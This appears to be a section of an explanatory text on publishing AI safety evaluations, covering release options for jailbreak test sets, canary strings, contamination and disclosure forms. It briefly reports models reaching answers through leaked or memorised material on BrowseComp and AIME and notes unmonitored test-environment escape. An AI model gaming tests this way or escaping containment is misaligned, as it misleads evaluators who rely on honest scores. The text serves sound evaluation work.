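After building its two evaluations, the operator has to decide who else may see them. If it publishes the conversations, outsiders can run the tests on other models and find mistakes the operator missed, such as a grader that counts 154 failures when there are only 60. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, argues more broadly that without public datasets like WildChat, only companies would know how people use chatbots, and nobody else could verify the companies' published summaries.

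Publishing the random sample mainly puts the people in the conversations at risk, because AI agents can sometimes identify them even after de-identification. An attacker would learn little from 100,000 mostly harmless conversations. The curated set is much more useful to attackers. In the earlier example, 20% of the 300 anchor prompts and 30% of the 700 newer ones succeeded against the new model, so releasing the full set would publish about 270 working attacks. Developers could also train on the prompts, which would contaminate the test.

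The choice arises only for conversations whose permission records allow sharing, which rules out the landlord letter.

### Five ways to release a test

| Option | People in the conversations | Working attacks | Training on the test | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Exposed | Anyone can get them | Likely | Everything |
| Release after an application | Depends on recipients keeping their promises | Harder to get | Possible, even if the terms forbid it | Everything, if approved |
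| Public sample, private remainder | Exposed only if in the sample | Only those in the sample | Models can still learn from similar prompts | The sample |
| Scores only | Hidden from outsiders | Hidden | Difficult if the operator runs the model | The score |
| Delayed release | Exposed later | Available later, when some have stopped working | Cannot affect earlier models' scores | Everything, but late |

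A publisher can make a full release less harmful by first removing the worst conversations, but this can ruin the data for safety testing. The public WildChat-4.8M omits toxic conversations that remain in a separate version, WildChat-4.8M-Full. Suppose the operator's newest random sample contains 75 harassment failures by the new model per 100,000 replies. If a filter removed nine in ten of the conversations that invite harassment before release, an outsider would measure only about 8 per 100,000. Filtering may not fully protect readers either. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* still found a good deal of explicit and toxic text in the version of WildChat it used.

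An operator can release the conversations unaltered to applicants it approves. Approval gives the people in the dataset some protection, but it does little to protect a test built from the data against contamination. *sharetrawl*, whose maintainers approve each request by hand, allows recipients to train models on the conversations if they apply their own filtering first. An operator that chose this option would have to forbid training explicitly, and it would have no reliable way to detect a breach.

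Zhao and colleagues, who created WildChat, withheld 14,743 conversations, about 1.4% of the total, for WildBench, a test of how well models handle difficult requests from real users. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildBench* that they agreed this with the WildChat team because developers train models on WildChat. They chose 1,024 tasks for the second version of the test, two months after releasing the first.

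This took almost nothing away from the public dataset. But the WildBench team kept only the last conversation from each device, so similar requests from the same people may still be in the public data. An operator should therefore split its own data by account. Withheld data also stops being private once somebody publishes it elsewhere.

#### Returning only scores

An evaluator can also keep the whole test private and run it for others. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with its private versions of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports the foundation's scores of 94.00% on the first edition and 69.17% on the second. It also discloses that it trained the model on the public part of the first edition but did not train it specifically for the second. Without that disclosure, readers might assume that keeping the test set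 private ruled out any advantage from training.

Running a test can reveal the prompts. If the operator sends its curated set to another company's model over the internet, that company receives all 1,000 prompts. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces. The operator should therefore run the service on its own computers, which is possible for models with downloadable weights. For a closed model, the operator would need the developer's promise not to keep the prompts and its own users' permission to send them. It should also limit how often it scores each developer's models, because a developer that submits many slightly different models can use the scores to tune its model to the hidden test.

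Outsiders also have to trust that the operator gives every model the same prompts. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, reduces the need for trust by publishing hashes of its 1,200 secret items, their wording and the grader. If the team later reveals the items, anyone can recompute the hashes and check whether anything changed. The team generates the items from a secret key, so after a leak it can produce a new test with a new key. The operator can publish hashes too, but it has to replace leaked conversations with new ones from users.

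#### Waiting before release

A delayed release works best for prompts that the operator has retired from its rolling set. By then the operator has had months to fix the weaknesses those prompts exploit, and nobody can use them to inflate scores the operator has already published. However, training on retired prompts may still help a model with similar ones in the current set, and an old attack may work on another company's model. Waiting also does not protect the people in the conversations, who may become easier to identify over time.

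A mix of these options suits the operator. Suppose 250 of its curated prompts came from JailbreakHub and 750 from its own logs. It can publish the 250 because they are already public, but not the result for each prompt, which would show attackers which old jailbreaks still work. It can test other companies' models on the other 750 and share only the scores, provided its research notice covers such testing. It should publish totals for the random sample.

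The operator can also run its method on public data and publish that result. Hicke and Tomlinson could not release the Bing Copilot conversations they analysed, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat. This lets outsiders check the method, but not the result on the private data.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that evaluators put in test files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training data. The practice spread from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks published in 2022. Evaluators included the BIG-bench string in other benchmarks, so that a developer who filtered for it would exclude them all.

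Developers do not treat canary strings consistently. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports dropping documents that contain them, along with some associated documents. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 can still reproduce the BIG-bench string, as can Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to the post, Google has confirmed that it does not filter on canaries and instead searches for the text of benchmark questions. The author considers this weaker because it misses online discussions of the answers and benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude. A Google employee replied that searching for the questions is the stronger method because it catches copies without a canary, but added that they would use both.

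If a model reproduces a canary string, that shows only that some text containing the string was not filtered out of its training data. That text may not include any test questions, because blog posts about AI evaluation contain the string too. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, therefore goes too far in concluding from the string that Google probably trained on a broad range of benchmark data.

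Anthropic's investigation is better evidence that filtering fails. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 calculated the wrong fraction but then gave the correct final answer, which did not follow from it. Anthropic found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, despite its attempts to remove them. Anthropic suggests that evaluators should put canary strings in both their tests and models' replies to those tests.

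A canary is still worth adding to the operator's files. A developer cannot search its training data for prompts it has never seen, but it can search for a published string, so the canary could help if the private set leaks. The operator should put the canary in a separate field of every record, because developers often copy individual conversations into a training mixture without the file's description. The prompt itself should not contain the canary, since the model might use it to recognize the test. Copies of an attack that users have posted on forums will not carry the canary.

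### Repeating a result after deletions

When users have their conversations removed, nobody can repeat the original test exactly. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* used the latest version of WildChat, which leaves out some users who asked to be removed. Someone who reran an older WildChat study on that version would get slightly different data. With *sharetrawl*, no older version remains after a removal, and a researcher who kept the removed conversation to make a result repeatable would break the access conditions.

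The operator can calculate how much deletions could change the failure rate. The new model fails on about 270 of the operator's 1,000 curated prompts, or 27%. If users withdraw 20 prompts, the rate on the remaining 980 must be between 25.5% (250 / 980) and 27.6% (270 / 980). Deletions could therefore explain why an outside auditor gets 26%, but a result of 22% would need another explanation, such as a change in the model or the grader.

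With each new version of the set, the operator should publish the original score beside the score recalculated on the remaining prompts. The operator should also publish a separate hash for each conversation, because a single hash of the whole file would stop matching after one deletion. It should add a secret random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could guess a short message, hash the guess and look for a match. When a user withdraws, the operator deletes the text and the random number, and an auditor can still verify the rest.

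Versioned reports are also useful when an evaluator discovers a mistake. In a changelog to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01%. A better check had found nine more problems that the model solved in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked them all as wrong without rerunning them. For a multi-agent version of the test, it blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 such problems, and the agents still solved five. Marking all nine as wrong may therefore have made the single-agent score slightly too low. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic published both scores and the reason for the change.

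### A disclosure form and an audit of current practice

Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a short form with every score. It has four fields.

- **Strata:** scores for each subgroup of the test, such as each language, with the number of items.
- **Elicitation budget:** the software used to run the test, its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them.
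- **Contamination controls:** an entry for each of the five types of contamination: "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether others can produce new items by the same procedure.

Readers can't interpret a jailbreak score unless the report states how many attempts were made per prompt, because that number can greatly change the score. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed on a single attempt. If the same fifth of the prompts always work, the success rate after five attempts is still 20%. If every prompt has an independent 20% chance each time, at least one of five attempts succeeds for 67% of prompts (1 − 0.8⁵).

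An evaluator who enters "unknown" on the form should say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the answer is confidential. Someone testing a closed model can then fill in the form honestly. However, the form cannot prevent false entries, and it is easy to claim too much. A worked example in the paper marks contamination during the test run as "controlled", but under the paper's own rules the entry should be "unknown", because nobody monitored whether the model had escaped its test environment.

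Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents to measure current practice. Angulo and colleagues calculated disclosure rates from 38 of them: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so the audit does not directly measure how developers report safety tests.

| Item | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
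|---|---|---|
| Scores by subgroup | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |

The 13% figure depends heavily on the threshold for a full report, because nearly every document included some of the details. The two coders also coded elicitation the same way in only 48% of the documents used to measure agreement. The finding that no document addressed all five types of contamination is more reliable, because neither coder found one that fully addressed derivative contamination. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any item in the scheme, but a system card covers dozens of tests and has little space for each.

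Agreement between the coders was low, with kappas from 0.00 to 0.35 for the eight items they coded. The zeros are misleading, because they concern two types of contamination that nearly every document ignored. The coders disagreed more seriously about contamination acquired during the test run. In 10 of the 18 remaining disputes, the disagreement was about whether the item applied. Angulo and colleagues have since written explicit rules for this, but nobody has tested them. An evaluator filling in the form at least knows how it ran its own test, which the coders had to infer.

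### The operator's completed record

The form has no fields for consent, drift or grading error, so the operator needs to add them. The record below uses the results from earlier examples and some invented details. The operator tested both sets in September 2026. The range for the random sample only covers sampling error.

| Field | Curated adversarial set | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.0: 300 anchor prompts, 700 rolling | 2.0: 100,000 prefixes |
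| Source | Own logs (750), JailbreakHub (250) | Own logs, user messages drawn at random |
| Permission | Logs: internal evaluation. JailbreakHub: licence and forum terms checked | Internal evaluation; excludes users who refused (20% of traffic) |
| Dates | Anchor: 2022–2023 and March 2026. Rolling: January–September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Settings | Five answers per prompt, averaged; no tools | One answer per prefix; live settings, no tools |
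| Result | Attacks succeed: 20% (anchor), 30% (rolling). Harmless controls refused: 4% | 75 harassment failures per 100,000 replies (57 to 93) |
| Labelling error | Grader misses 10% of failures and flags 0.1% of acceptable replies; uncorrected results were 18% and 27% | Same grader; people read all 167 flagged replies, and the result allows for missed failures |
| Drift check | Old model: 60% (anchor), 35% (rolling) | New model on March prefixes: 60 per 100,000; the rise to 75 may be chance |
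| Contamination check | Fresh prompts succeed 9 points more often than matched public ones; cause unclear | Test accounts kept out of training |
| Direct | Controlled for log prompts only | Controlled |
| Derivative | Not controlled: users copy attacks from forums | Unknown: nobody traced the sources |
| Temporal | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Distributional | Unknown: reworded prompts not yet tested | Not controlled: the sample should resemble ordinary use |
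| Acquired | Not applicable: no tools | Not applicable: no tools |
| Regeneration | Selection rules published; next refresh December 2026 | Sampling procedure published; new sample before each release |
| Removals | None since version 2.0 | None since version 2.0 |
| Access | JailbreakHub prompts public, without individual results; scores only for the rest | Totals public; outside evaluators may check the grader on conversations whose users agreed to it |
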